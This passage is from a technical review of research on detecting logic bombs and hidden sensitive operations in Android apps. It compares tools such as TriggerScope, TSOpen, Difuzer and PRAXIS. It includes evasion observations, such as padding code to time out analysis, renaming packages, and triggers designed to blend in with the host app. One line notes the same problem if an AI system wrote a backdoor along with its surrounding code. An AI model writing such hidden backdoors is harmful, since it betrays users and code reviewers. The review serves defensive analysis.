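| FlowDroid | 6,289 of 9,084 | 2 of 9 |
| TriggerScope | 35 of 9,313 | 0 of 14 |

Two of these comparisons are lopsided. FlowDroid is designed to find data leaks, as Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge, and they counted every app with at least one sensitive flow as flagged. DroidAPIMiner classifies an app by its nearest neighbours, and at most 14 of an app's thousands of possible neighbours were malicious. Still, anyone training a classifier on logic bombs would face a similar shortage, since few confirmed examples exist.

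### A replication with very different numbers

Fratantonio and colleagues could not share their tool, TriggerScope, so Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, rebuilt it from the published description. Their version, TSOpen, uses FlowDroid to model the app. Fratantonio and colleagues looked at the work and saw no significant problem with its design.

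Samhi and Bartel ran TSOpen on 508,122 apps from AndroZoo, an archive for researchers. TSOpen finished analyzing 79.9% of the apps within an hour each and flagged 99,651 apps. Of the 522,300 triggers it reported, 98% concerned time.

There were too many apps to inspect by hand, so Samhi and Bartel estimated the false positives with VirusTotal. They counted an app flagged by TSOpen as a false positive if none of VirusTotal's scanners also flagged it. By this measure, 69,822 apps were false positives, or 17.2% of the 405,810 that TSOpen finished analyzing. The measure is lenient because an app that a scanner flags for its advertising counts as a correct detection even when the trigger has nothing to do with the advertising. With a stricter threshold for classifying an app as malware, the rate rises to 24.6%.

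The analysis time grew roughly exponentially with the number of objects and branches in the app, and the step that builds and simplifies path predicates accounted for about a third of the timeouts. Samhi and Bartel point out that a developer could add useless objects to keep the analysis from finishing.

For a closer comparison they collected 11,338 harmless apps from Google Play by the original criteria.

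| | TriggerScope | TSOpen |
|---|---|---|
| Apps analysed | 9,518 | 7,297 |
| With a suspicious check | 462 | 4,824 |
| With a suspicious check on a sensitive operation | 117 | 3,636 |
| Left after the post-filters | 35 | 3,099 |

TriggerScope's total here counts an app twice if it belonged to two of the original groups. Samhi and Bartel give TSOpen's false positive rate as 27.3%, but they divide by all 11,338 apps, including those that TSOpen did not finish analyzing. TSOpen flagged 42% of the apps it finished.

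They then found two ways to get back to a rate near 0.3%. The first was to shorten the list of 12,755 sensitive operations, either by deleting more than 90% of the entries at random or by deleting just the 68 most frequent. The most frequent entry was the function that puts text on the screen, which suggests that the list had little to do with harm. The second way was to ignore all code outside the app's own package. That left 31 flagged apps, but it meant skipping more than 93% of the code in some apps, and an attacker could avoid detection by renaming a package.

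Milder changes helped less. Leaving out well-known libraries reduced the number of flagged apps from 3,099 to 1,701, and then discarding triggers whose values the symbolic execution could not resolve reduced it to 381. The age of the apps and the method of building the call graph made little difference.

The filtering discards malicious apps along with harmless ones. On a set of malicious apps, TSOpen missed 45.7% with the full list of sensitive operations, and between 70% and 95% with a list short enough to bring false positives down to the original rate. These figures do not measure how many logic bombs it missed, because a malicious app does not have to contain one.

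### Why the two disagree

Samhi and Bartel could not reproduce the original rate from the description in the *TriggerScope* paper. They suspect that *TriggerScope* left out well-known libraries without mentioning it and used a different list of sensitive operations from TSOpen's. Neither explanation accounts for the full difference. TSOpen finds ten times as many apps with a suspicious check before the list of sensitive operations is even used, and leaving out libraries removes less than half of the flagged apps.

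The examples in their paper suggest a different cause, which is how TSOpen handles elapsed time. One harmless trigger comes from card.io, a library for scanning payment cards, which keeps trying to open the camera until a certain time has passed since the first attempt. Another comes from TrackMe, an app with a trial period. Its code subtracts a stored date from the current time, converts the result to days and tests whether it is less than 15. TSOpen reports this condition as `#now cmp 15`, a comparison of the current time with the number 15. This leaves out the subtraction, so a check on a duration looks like a check against a fixed date.

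TriggerScope's numbered clock readings and full expression trees should prevent most mistakes of this kind. Samhi and Bartel describe no such numbering in TSOpen. Their counts also fit this explanation. Of the 9,535 triggers in the closer comparison, only 304 concerned location and 132 concerned text messages, so at least 2,663 of the 3,099 flagged apps had only time triggers. The two tools therefore seem to define a narrow time condition differently. Nobody has confirmed this by running both on the same apps. The list of the original harmless apps is lost, and TriggerScope's developers could not run it on the new ones.

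If this is the cause, the low rate comes with missed detections, because malware also measures elapsed time. One malicious app that Samhi and Bartel found, com.allen.mp, waits until four hours after a stored starting time, then sends the phone's number, model and operator to a server. MoonSms waits for 12 hours after its last recorded connection. A detector that flags only fixed dates would miss both conditions, and one that flags any elapsed-time check would flag every app that retries a failed connection. Making the rule narrower or broader does not avoid this problem, because the harmless and malicious checks have the same form.

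Conditions on text messages are much rarer in harmless apps, so they are a better signal, but the condition alone still doesn't show whether it guards a backdoor. An app called LittlePhoto compares each incoming message with `$$@@&&$$`, and a match lets a stranger install other apps on the phone. Exam Tool, which helps students cheat, compares each message with "zebinjo", and a match makes the phone vibrate in a coded pattern. Both apps test for a fixed string that no one would send by accident, and they differ only in the code that runs after a match.

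Samhi, Bissyandé and Klein (2022) measured this more directly in *TriggerZoo* by planting one condition in each of 406 apps, with a harmful operation behind it in 240 and a harmless one in 166. TSOpen flagged 32 of the 215 harmful cases it could analyse (15%) and 15 of the 148 harmless ones (10%). The detection rate is low partly because the planted conditions were of ten kinds, including whether music was playing and whether the phone had a camera, and TSOpen models only three of them. But the small gap between the two rates is what one would expect of a method that judges the condition and hardly looks at the operation. TriggerScope's approach also found only 2 of the 30 logic bombs that Samhi and colleagues confirmed with Difuzer, a detector that judges conditions differently.

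### What an extracted condition is good for

A narrow condition is therefore unreliable as an automatic verdict on an app, but it works much better as information for a person examining the app. For each trigger, *TSOpen* reports the if statement, the class and method that contain it, the sensitive operation it controls and the predicates involved. Samhi and Bartel used this output to examine 200 apps by hand and needed less than two minutes on average to locate the malicious code. Their work also produced TrigDB, a public collection of 34 malicious apps with logic bombs and 34 harmless apps with similar conditions.

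A tester can also use the condition to trigger the operation. Fratantonio and colleagues confirmed their suspicion about MyRemotePhone by installing it on a phone and sending the message "MPS: gps". The phone replied with its position a few seconds later. RemoteLock's password is fifty letters long, so a tester would have almost no chance of guessing it with random messages, but needs only one message once the password is known.

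Sometimes the code doesn't contain the value that a condition compares its input against. For RCSAndroid, TriggerScope reported that the sender's number had to end with one value and the message had to begin with another, and that the app read both values from the phone's storage. An analyst then knows the form of the command but still has to find the values. The guarded operation was suspicious enough by itself, because on older versions of Android it kept the message from reaching the user's normal messaging app. If a remote server evaluates the condition, even less of it can be extracted from the code.

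Recent work extends the idea to conditions set without an if statement. Archer, a tool that Samhi and colleagues built for scheduled jobs, finds which code a job will start and what must be true before it starts. For example, a programmer might create a settings object, call a function on it to require that the phone is charging, put the object in a job request and pass the request to the scheduler. Archer tracks the setting through these objects to the scheduler and reports "charging = true" as a condition of the job.

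In a random sample of 100 conditions that Archer extracted from ordinary and malicious apps, 96 were correct. In the other four, it identified the right kind of condition but not the value, which the app computed while running. To measure whether the conditions help a tester, the researchers ran seven small test apps in an emulator with the same automated input, first with default settings and then with settings that met the extracted conditions. The share of the apps' own code that ran rose from 60% to 77% on average.

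They repeated the exercise with a sample of Scylla, advertising malware that had got into Google Play. Scylla uses a scheduled job to keep one of its services running. When the screen is off, the service opens a zero-size window, loads advertisements in it and generates fake clicks. With the extracted conditions in place, this code ran in the emulator, where an analyst could observe it.

The conditions that Archer extracts do not separate malicious apps from harmless ones any better than TriggerScope's do. Archer found conditions in 44% of the harmless apps that use these scheduling functions and 41% of the malicious ones. The most common condition in both groups was a simple delay.

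These methods also depend on the call graph. If an arrow between a condition and a sensitive operation is missing, neither TriggerScope nor TSOpen will report the condition. Islam and Guan compared FlowDroid's graphs with the calls that DroidBench's small test apps made when they ran. On average the graphs contained 74% of the calls, but only 51% in the apps that check for an emulator. Archer fills some of the gaps, and 88 of 100 arrows that its developers sampled were correct. An analyst can check a reported condition in a few minutes, but she has no comparably quick way to find out whether a tool that reports nothing has missed one.

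## Judging whether a guarded operation fits the app

Most of the hidden sensitive operations that a detector finds in apps are ordinary programming. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Hidden Sensitive Operations in Android apps*, ran their detector, HiSenDroid, on 10,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless apps. It found 45,342 such operations, of which they judged 43,141, or 95%, to be conventional. The most common condition checks the Android version, so that the app calls a newer function only on phones that have it. Others check which button the user pressed, whether a file exists, whether the user has granted a permission, whether the phone is on Wi-Fi, which message has arrived from another component, or what a saved setting contains.

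HiSenDroid discards these cases with a whitelist, which left 2,231 operations, 1,790 in malicious apps and 441 in harmless ones that no antivirus scanner had flagged. Sun and colleagues read the code and confirmed in 1,938 cases that the developer had deliberately hidden a call that needs a permission. Even if all 293 unconfirmed cases were in harmless apps, the other 148 operations in those apps would be confirmed cases. The scanners may have missed some malware, but harmless apps also hide things on purpose, as games do when they detect an emulator.

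A whitelist of acceptable conditions also applies one standard to every app, so it cannot account for the fact that reading the phone's location after some check is ordinary in a navigation app but strange in a calculator.

### Learning from the circumstances of a call

Yang and colleagues built AppContext on the idea that the circumstances of a sensitive call reveal more than the call itself. For each call, AppContext records the function, its permission, the event that triggers it, and which of 142 kinds of input, such as the clock or a database, affect the guard conditions. For MoonSms's night-time message, it records a change in signal strength as the trigger and the calendar as an input that affects the guard conditions. The greeting that the user sends has the same function and permission, but a click triggers it and none of the 142 kinds of input affect whether it is sent.

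The researchers trained a support vector machine on labelled calls from 202 malicious and 633 harmless apps, and counted an app as malicious if any of its calls was. They repeated the test with some of the information removed.

| Information given to the classifier | Malicious apps found | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Function and permission | 169 | 78 |
| Event trigger | 163 | 78 |
| Inputs to the guard conditions | 150 | 26 |
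| Event trigger and guard inputs | 187 | 27 |
| Everything | 192 | 27 |

AppContext found 187 of the 202 malicious apps using only the event trigger and the guard inputs, and not which sensitive function the apps called. A guard condition was sometimes evidence that an app was harmless. Some harmless apps read the phone's ID number only after an automatic login had succeeded, while malware read it and sent it to a server unconditionally.

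The test was fairly easy because Yang and colleagues divided the calls at random, so calls from the same app could be in both the training and the test data. They also labelled every sensitive call in a known malicious package as malicious, even one that pauses a media player. AppContext's "context" does not include the app's purpose, so the tool does not distinguish between a greetings app that sends a text message when the signal strength changes and a mobile network testing tool that does the same.

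Pan and colleagues looked instead at how a condition relates to the code it guards. In ordinary code the two are usually connected. For example, an app might check that the camera is ready and then take a picture with it. A condition that hides something tends to check only whether it is the right moment to run the hidden code. A time bomb might wait for a certain date and then steal private data, but the theft itself doesn't use the date.

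The detector HSOMiner describes each branching point with seven numbers. Three cover whether the condition depends on input from the system or the user, how much the sensitive operations on the two branches differ, and how much the variables differ. The other four measure how closely each branch is linked to the condition, through shared data and through related functions. In one of the paper's examples, a time bomb and an ordinary check for permission to use the internet both get the maximum score for how much the operations on their two branches differ, but only the permission check shares data with the code it guards.

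Pan and colleagues trained HSOMiner on 213 apps with a known hidden operation and 213 without. In cross-validation, 98% of its reports were correct and it found 94.4% of the hidden operations. They then ran it on their collection of 338,354 apps, and it flagged 63,372, the 18.7% mentioned earlier. They checked 125 apps by hand and judged its result correct for 123.

The agreement was only that the app hid a sensitive operation. Pan and colleagues make clear that HSOMiner is not meant to determine whether the operation is harmful. Samhi and Bartel reported an average of two minutes per app for their own inspections. At that rate, an auditor would need more than 2,100 hours to go through the list.

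### How Difuzer finds an unusual guard

Samhi and colleagues designed Difuzer to produce a much shorter list. It finds conditions that depend on information about the phone or its surroundings, measures the code each one guards, and then reports the conditions that look different from those in harmless apps.

For the first step, the researchers compiled a list of 1,285 functions that supply such information. They searched 28 versions of the Android framework for functions whose names begin with "get" or "is", in classes that deal with system services, stored data, text messages, telephony, location or the internet. Some information, such as the phone's brand, comes from a stored field rather than a function, so Difuzer adds a dummy function call wherever the app reads one of these fields.

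Like MalFlows, Difuzer adds a dummy call before every if statement so that FlowDroid can trace where the tested values come from. For example, if an app acts only when the phone's network is Russian, the analysis shows that the condition depends on the network's country.

The list appears to omit functions that read the time. Java's usual ones belong to none of the classes the researchers searched, and time is not among the ten most common kinds of condition that Difuzer flagged. If the list does omit them, Difuzer would never examine the date check in the soldiers' navigation app.

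In the second step, Difuzer computes nine features for each condition. "Guarded code" here means the code on both branches.

| Feature | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Number of sensitive functions that the guarded code calls | Most ordinary conditions guard few or none |
| Whether the guarded code uses native code | Native code is harder to analyse |
| Whether it loads further code while running | An analysis of the package may miss that code |
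| Whether it uses reflection, which lets a program choose a function by name at run time | Many static tools cannot tell which function will run |
| Whether it starts a background task | The user does not see the task |
| Whether it uses values from the condition | A bomb's payload usually has no need of them |
| Number of the app's own functions that only this code calls | Functions written for a bomb have no other use |
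| Number of sensitive functions that only this code calls | The same reason |
| Difference between the sensitive functions on the two branches | One branch may be a cover for the other |

The last feature is a Jaccard distance, which HSOMiner also uses. If *X*ₜ and *X*ᶠ are the sets of sensitive functions that the program calls when the condition is true and when it is false, the distance is

*D* = 1 − |*X*ₜ ∩ *X*ᶠ| / |*X*ₜ ∪ *X*ᶠ|.

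Sun and colleagues describe an app that checks whether any of three popular emulators is present. If it finds none, it reads the phone's ID, phone number and SIM card ID, and sends all three by text message to a fixed number. This branch uses four sensitive functions. The other branch only manipulates some text, so the branches share no sensitive functions and *D* = 1 − 0/4 = 1. If the other branch also sent a text message, they would share one function out of four, and *D* would be 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

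In the navigation app, both branches make a network request through the same function, but they request different routes. The feature compares only function names, so the distance is 1 − 1/1 = 0, the score of a completely harmless condition.

For the third step, Samhi and colleagues used a one-class support vector machine, which needs only normal examples, because they had too few confirmed logic bombs to train an ordinary classifier. They trained it on 10,000 conditions from harmless apps. It treats each condition's nine features as a point and finds the smallest sphere, in a transformed space, that contains most of the training points. A new condition that falls outside the sphere counts as abnormal.

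The model was 99.91% accurate in cross-validation, but this is weak evidence that it can find logic bombs. All the test conditions came from harmless apps, so a model that accepted every condition would have scored 100%.

### What the hand checks found

Samhi and colleagues ran Difuzer on 10,000 malicious apps from 2020. It flagged at least one operation in 339 of them, or in 259 excluding third-party libraries. Outside those libraries, the taint analysis found 146,018 conditions that depended on the listed functions, and the anomaly detector cut these to 2,435. The whole analysis took about 34 seconds per app.

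The researchers then read the code of 102 of the 259 apps. For each one, they looked up why antivirus scanners had flagged it and checked whether the guarded code showed that behavior. It did in 30 apps, which they counted as logic bombs. One was a cleaning app that tries to detect emulators by comparing the phone's ID with a file of invalid IDs. If the phone seems real, the app collects its location, its number, details of its Wi-Fi connection and much else. The published success rate of 29.7% is 30 out of 101 because it excludes one app that only warned its user about running on an emulator.

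A search of the other 157 apps for the same kind of condition, in classes and functions with the same names, found 16 more bombs. The resulting collection of 46 apps, DataBomb, is public.

That success rate applies only to apps already known to be malicious. Difuzer also flagged 354 of 10,000 harmless apps, slightly more than the 339 malicious apps it flagged, so a flag on its own is no evidence that an app is malware. One of the harmless apps checks the phone's processor type and copies a matching file of native code, which is unusual by Difuzer's measures but has an ordinary purpose.

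None of the nine features records what a condition tests, although that information might have helped to separate the malicious apps from the harmless ones. Among the conditions that Difuzer flagged, 374 in the malicious apps tested the phone's model, manufacturer or similar details, compared with 19 in the harmless apps.

A rebuilt TriggerScope found only 2 of the 30 bombs, but this comparison favours Difuzer because the apps were selected using Difuzer. Samhi and colleagues therefore took another 102 apps that TriggerScope had flagged in the same collection. Of the ten bombs the tools reported in these apps, two were found by both, five only by Difuzer, and three only by TriggerScope.

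The researchers attribute Difuzer's three misses to gaps in its list of functions. Nearly 99% of TriggerScope's reports concerned time, so the lack of a clock function in Difuzer's list is a likely cause. An auditor who used both tools would find more logic bombs than with either alone, but would also have to read TriggerScope's false alarms, which accounted for 97 of the 102 apps in its sample.

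### Comparing an app with others of its kind

Difuzer has no information about what an app is for, so it compares a condition in a calculator with conditions from every kind of harmless app. *Improving Logic Bomb Identification in Android Apps via Context-Aware Anomaly Detection*, by Alecci, Samhi and colleagues, extends Difuzer to address this. The extended version, Difuzer++, computes the same nine features but compares each app only with similar ones.

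The researchers collected 375,135 harmless apps from Google Play that had English descriptions, and sorted them into 49 groups in four different ways. One way was simply to use Google Play's own 49 categories. The other three used the descriptions:

- LDA, a topic model, treats each description as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of likely words.
- K-means gathers descriptions into clusters around average points.
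- G-CatA, the researchers' own method, uses OpenAI's text-embedding models to turn each description into numbers that reflect its meaning.

Difuzer++ has a separate one-class model for each group, 196 in all, each trained on 10,000 conditions from that group's apps. It assigns a new app to a group based on the app's description or category, then applies that group's model to the app's conditions.

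The test of the four methods used 45 of the DataBomb apps, leaving out one whose description could not be found. Without grouping, Difuzer flagged 288 operations, including all 45 bombs. With G-CatA, it flagged 65, including 36 of the bombs, so it avoided most of the false alarms but missed a fifth of the bombs. The comparison is unfair to the new methods because DataBomb contains only bombs that the original Difuzer had found.

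A second test used 3,743 malicious apps from Google Play that Difuzer had never analysed. Alecci and colleagues read the code of a random sample of the apps that each method flagged.

| Grouping | Apps flagged | Apps read | With a logic bomb | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 132 | 46 | 6 | 13% |
| Google Play categories | 383 | 58 | 20 | 34% |
| LDA | 45 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| K-means | 256 | 54 | 13 | 24% |
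| G-CatA | 189 | 51 | 30 | 59% |

The paper's headline result is a rise in the share of logic bombs from 29.7% to 58.8% when context was added, but those two figures come from different collections of apps. On the same apps, the share rose from 13.0% to 58.8%, a larger increase than the headline one. The samples are small, and 30 out of 51 is compatible with a true share between about 45% and 71%, but even 45% is well above the result without grouping.

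G-CatA had the highest share of flagged apps with bombs, but Google Play's categories may have found more in total. If the samples are representative, about 111 of the 189 apps G-CatA flagged contain bombs, compared with about 132 of the 383 flagged using Google Play's categories. An auditor would have to read about twice as many apps to find 21 more with bombs. LDA's short list would include only about 24 apps with bombs.

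The reason grouping helped is less clear. One of the apps that Difuzer++ caught is a simple bubble-shooting game that reads the identity of the nearest phone mast, which reveals the phone's rough location, and runs malicious code only if it gets a result. Alecci and colleagues present this as a case where context matters, because such a game does not need the phone's location. But the nine features only count sensitive functions without identifying them, so the model for a group of games can learn that they rarely guard many sensitive calls, but not that they rarely read the location.

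The grouped and ungrouped models also had different training data. The ungrouped model learned from a separate random sample of 10,000 harmless apps, while the grouped models learned from the much larger Google Play collection. Training one model on that whole collection, and another 49 on groups chosen at random, would show how much of the improvement came from grouping similar apps. Alecci and colleagues report neither test, nor do they report how often Difuzer++ flags harmless apps. They list a precision of 98.56% among their contributions, but this figure matches the grouped models' cross-validation accuracy, which, like Difuzer's 99.91%, comes from harmless apps only.

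Grouping also has the practical drawback of needing many comparable programs with honest descriptions. The researchers dropped more than half of the harmless apps they started with because those apps had no available description or category, or no description in English. And because developers write the descriptions themselves, a dishonest developer can influence which apps hers is compared with.

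### Code that does not belong to its host

Much of this work assumes that a logic bomb is foreign to the app around it, an assumption Alecci and colleagues state openly. Malware authors often repackage a legitimate app by inserting code they already have and publishing the result, as with MoonSms. The inserted code has its own functions, does something unrelated to the app's purpose, and shares little data with the rest of the program.

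Three of Difuzer's features measure this separation directly. One records whether the guarded code uses values from the condition, and the other two count functions that nothing else calls. HSOMiner measures the separation through the links between the condition and its branches. HiSenDroid is the strictest, since its rules exclude any branch that uses a variable from the condition.

There is good evidence that malware authors reuse logic bombs. The 16 apps that Samhi and colleagues added to DataBomb had bombs in classes and functions with the same names as those containing bombs they already knew. Reused code is likely to be a poor fit for at least some of the apps that contain it.

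But a logic bomb can also need the value that triggers it. Sun and colleagues describe an app that replies to an incoming text message if the sender's number has a certain prefix. In their printed code, the condition and the reply use the same variable, so HiSenDroid's own rule should have excluded it. A program that forwarded only the text messages from a victim's bank would have the same structure, because it would check a message's sender and then forward that message.

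The assumption that a backdoor's operation will look out of place is weakest when one author writes the whole program. RemoteLock's built-in password unlocks a phone, and MyRemotePhone's keywords reveal a phone's location. The apps offer these same services, so comparing them with similar apps would give little reason for suspicion. TriggerScope found both backdoors because it examined the conditions that trigger them. The soldiers' navigation app is a similar case, and the same problem would arise if an AI system wrote both a backdoor and the code around it.

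DataBomb cannot be used to estimate how common such cases are. Difuzer selected every app in it, partly by how separate the guarded code was from the rest of the app, so bombs that blended in with their hosts were less likely to be included. Testing on DataBomb will therefore make the assumption look more reliable than it is. *TriggerZoo*'s bombs were not selected this way, but they were inserted into finished apps, which is the situation the assumption describes. *Beyond Conventional Triggers* (2026) challenged the assumption directly, reporting that conditions designed to match the host app's own function consistently evaded current detectors.

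## Language models that reconstruct behaviour and judge its context

A human analyst looking for a backdoor that resembles the code around it would ask what the code does and whether the app has any reason to do it. PRAXIS, the detector that Song and colleagues described in July 2026, uses a language model to answer these questions. It lists harmful things the app might do, keeps the ones it can trace in the code, and judges those together. Other detectors, including *MARD* (2026) and *Moirae* (2026), also divide the analysis among several language-model agents.

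### From a guess to a chain of functions

PRAXIS starts with five kinds of signal from an app: permissions and components from the manifest, calls to sensitive functions and intents exchanged with the system from the bytecode, and function names from native libraries. It then prompts a language model to read these signals as an attacker would and propose aims they could serve. Each proposal must cite at least one signal, but the model is instructed to lean towards including plausible aims, so many of the proposals are wrong.

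The fake banking app mentioned earlier has the label "Hamrah Bank", Persian for "Mobile Bank", and a login screen that imitates a real bank's. It requests permission to receive and read text messages and to use the internet. Its manifest declares a receiver for arriving messages, and its code calls `createFromPdu`, which turns raw message data into a readable message. PRAXIS proposed from these signals that the app steals text messages to get the one-time passwords that banks send. A legitimate messaging app could produce the same signals, so the proposal is only a guess at this point.

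To test it, PRAXIS divides the proposed behaviour into an *entry* that starts it, a *source* of sensitive data, and an *effect*. Here the entry is the function that runs when a message arrives, the source is the code that parses the message, and the effect is the code that sends it over the network. PRAXIS then searches the app for functions that could fill each role. A cheaper language model has already summarised every function outside third-party libraries, and PRAXIS compares these summaries by meaning with a description of the role. It also searches the decompiled code for names that suggest the role, such as `createFromPdu`. It gives the comparison a weight of 0.7 and the name search 0.3.

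PRAXIS keeps the ten best candidates for each role, which gives up to 1,000 combinations per proposal. If *E*, *S* and *F* are the sets of candidates for entry, source and effect, the combinations that survive are

*T* = {(*e*, *s*, *f*) ∈ *E* × *S* × *F* : Reach(*e*, *s*) ∧ Reach(*s*, *f*)}.

One function can reach another in four ways:

Reach(*x*, *y*) ⇔ Call(*x*, *y*) ∨ Component(*x*, *y*) ∨ State(*x*, *y*) ∨ *x* = *y*.

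Call(*x*, *y*) is true if a chain of calls connects functions *x* and *y*. Component(*x*, *y*) is true if they belong to different components and one component starts or messages the other. State(*x*, *y*) is true if one function writes shared data, such as a saved setting, and the other reads it. The last term covers a single function that fills two roles, such as receiving a message and parsing it. If *T* is empty, PRAXIS discards the proposal.

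Song and colleagues define this test fairly loosely, so two functions can pass because their components communicate, even if the functions themselves exchange nothing. The language model therefore reads the code of each neighbouring pair in a chain, then assesses whether the chain as a whole carries out the proposed behaviour. In the banking app, the confirmed chain runs from the message receiver through the parsing code and a background task to an HTTP request. The app also reads an identifier for the phone and sends it with the message.

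The test can also be too strict, because background tasks often break the chain of calls. *Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious app whose message receiver puts each message in a queue. Android later runs the code that sends it, so a search through the call graph may stop at the queue. Their detector uses the call graph as a guide but lets the language model choose where to look next. PRAXIS would need to find the link through one of its four relations or drop the proposal.

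### Judging the confirmed behaviours

Reading text messages and sending data to a server are both common in harmless apps. PRAXIS therefore adds two kinds of context to decide whether a confirmed behaviour is malicious.

To judge user awareness, PRAXIS traces backwards from the behaviour to the events that can start it. If only background events can start it, such as an arriving message or a scheduled job, PRAXIS labels the user "non-aware". If the user starts the behaviour from a screen, a language model summarises the screen, and PRAXIS checks whether the summary and any text on the button would lead the user to expect the behaviour. If PRAXIS cannot find the starting event, it assigns the label "unknown".

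The use of the screen as evidence dates back to at least 2014, when Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *AsDroid*, compared the text on parts of the screen with what the code behind them does. They chose 182 apps with potentially problematic permissions, and *AsDroid* reported stealthy behaviour in 113 of them, with 28 false positives and 11 misses. InconPreter, the tool in *What's Done Is Not What's Claimed*, explains such mismatches to users in plain language and lets them assess the risk.

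Behaviour that users are unaware of is not necessarily malicious. For example, a cloud-backup app uploads files in the background, as its users want. PRAXIS therefore also considers the app's functional context, or what the app openly offers its users. It infers this mainly from summaries of the app's screens, and also from its label, store category and class names. The developer controls most of this material, so a dishonest developer could write screens that make harmful behaviour look expected.

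The language model then receives all the confirmed behaviours at once, with their code evidence and context. Its instructions are to look for a way they combine into an attack, not to count how many look suspicious. It reported that the banking app intercepts messages without the user's knowledge and sends them elsewhere. It also noted that the app imitates Bank Mellat but has no connection to the bank's servers and no code for banking transactions.

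### Detectors that judge the pieces separately

Two language-model detectors from 2025, LAMD and ForeDroid, start from individual sensitive calls. LAMD (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) extracts the *backward slice* of each call, the instructions that can affect the call or its arguments. A language model then summarises each sliced function, combines the summaries into a description of how the app uses each sensitive call, and judges the app from these descriptions.

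ForeDroid follows chains of calls from an entry point to a sensitive function and summarises each chain. It then uses a one-class support vector machine, the kind of model Difuzer uses, to discard chains that resemble those in harmless apps.

Both detectors missed the banking app. According to Song and colleagues, the app can reach each sensitive call by many paths, and LAMD's summary of them all obscured the one malicious path. ForeDroid examined the chain that receives messages and the chain that sends data, judged each ordinary, and discarded both before connecting them.

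LAMD keeps some information that PRAXIS does not collect systematically. Its slices include variables in branch conditions that decide whether the sensitive call runs, so a date check in the same function would stay in the slice. Qian and colleagues also test the language model's understanding of each slice by having it list the variables that affect the call, including those that affect it through a condition. LAMD revises the model's summary if less than 95% of the list is correct. This check raised F1 from about 87% to 90%.

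Slicing can more easily miss a condition in another function. As Qian and colleagues describe it, slicing continues into the calling function only if the current slice uses a variable whose origin has not yet been found. If a function checks the date and then calls another function that needs no arguments, the slice could leave out the date check. Even a check that the slice includes can influence the verdict only if it also appears in two rounds of summaries.

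### Results on three kinds of app

Song and colleagues assembled 1,033 apps in three sets. The first has 300 malicious and 300 harmless apps from 2024 to 2026. The second has one malicious app from each of 163 families. The third has 270 harmless apps that each request at least nine permissions Android classifies as dangerous, which is common among backup and security apps.

The researchers compared PRAXIS with LAMD, ForeDroid, Drebin and three classifiers that learn from graphs of function calls. PRAXIS, LAMD and ForeDroid all used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and they took the majority verdict from three runs of each. They trained Drebin and the three classifiers on 30,000 apps from 2021 to 2023.

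| Detector | Recent malware missed | Recent harmless apps flagged | Malware families missed | High-permission harmless apps flagged | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAXIS | 11.7% | 3.3% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 87.4 |
| Drebin | 27.3% | 3.3% | 25.2% | 65.2% | 68.8 |
| MaskDroid | 31.3% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 72.6% | 63.8 |
| MalScan | 49.3% | 8.3% | 39.3% | 60.0% | 55.7 |
| LAMD | 50.0% | 15.0% | 26.9% | 80.0% | 55.0 |
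| ForeDroid | 56.0% | 10.7% | 37.4% | 54.1% | 53.5 |
| MsDroid | 44.0% | 31.0% | 36.8% | 75.2% | 52.6 |

PRAXIS's 18.6-point lead over Drebin in overall F1 depends heavily on the third set, where it flagged about 35 of the 270 high-permission apps and Drebin flagged about 176. Without that set, the overall scores would be roughly 91 for PRAXIS and 84 for Drebin. The two detectors had the same false positive rate on recent harmless apps, and across the 163 families PRAXIS missed only about seven fewer than Drebin. Its main advantages are that it finds more of the recent malware and does not treat a long list of permissions as evidence of malware.

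A language model may also recognise malware it read about in training. Song and colleagues chose the 163 families partly because each had a detailed threat report, but they do not discuss this risk among the threats to their study's validity. Qian and colleagues tested LAMD on apps that appeared after its language model's training cutoff. Its F1 score was 85.7, compared with about 90 on their main test sets.

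LAMD's results are a reason to be cautious about any single test. In its developers' main tests, it missed about 8% of malware and flagged about 1.3% of harmless apps. In Song and colleagues' test of recent apps, it missed half the malware and flagged 15% of the harmless apps, even with a newer language model. PRAXIS's figures come from its developers' test, and they could change as much if another team chose the apps.

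PRAXIS cost about $0.60 per app, including $0.56 for the function summaries. At that price, analysing the 338,354 apps that Pan and colleagues scanned with HSOMiner would cost about $200,000. Using GPT-5.2 for the reasoning steps raised the cost to $1.23 per app and gave a slightly lower F1 of 85.4. That version flagged only 7.4% of the high-permission apps but missed 20% of recent malware. GPT-5.4-mini flagged more of the high-permission apps (22.2%) and missed less of the recent malware (8.1%).

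### What grounding in code contributes

Song and colleagues removed one part of PRAXIS at a time and repeated the tests.

| Version | Recent malware missed | Recent harmless apps flagged | Malware families missed | High-permission harmless apps flagged | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 11.7% | 3.3% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 87.4 |
| Proposals based only on sensitive calls | 20.0% | 1.7% | 33.7% | 7.4% | 83.3 |
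| No verification in code | 9.8% | 21.7% | 24.5% | 47.4% | 74.9 |
| No context | 95.3% | 4.4% | 67.5% | 1.5% | 24.7 |

Without verification, PRAXIS flagged nearly half of the high-permission apps. A language model can propose many plausible attacks for an app with access to messages, contacts and location, and this version didn't have to find code that carried them out. Verification removed most of these false alarms, while the share of recent malware missed rose only slightly, from 9.8% to 11.7%.

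Qian and colleagues found a similar effect with Malaika, which labels the behaviour of malicious apps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Across 20 apps, the complete system assigned 75 techniques that analysts had documented for each app's malware family and 37 that they had not. When the researchers removed the static-analysis tools and let the language model browse the decompiled files, it assigned 42 documented techniques and 121 undocumented ones.

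Some of the difference may arise because the version without the tools processed less than a third as much text. An undocumented technique is also not always an error, because the family's list may omit something the app does. Even so, removing the tools had a far larger effect than removing the agent that reviews each finding, which changed the counts only to 78 and 40.

A stronger language model can make up for part of the missing help. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.7, assigned 159 documented techniques and 110 undocumented ones. It found twice as much as Malaika, but a larger share of its claims lacked support. In one spyware sample, it inferred administrator-level access from a list of dangerous permissions, and it inferred an encrypted channel from lightly scrambled strings. Malaika made a similar mistake on that sample when it took a permission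 to draw over other apps as evidence that the app captured users' input.

### What context contributes

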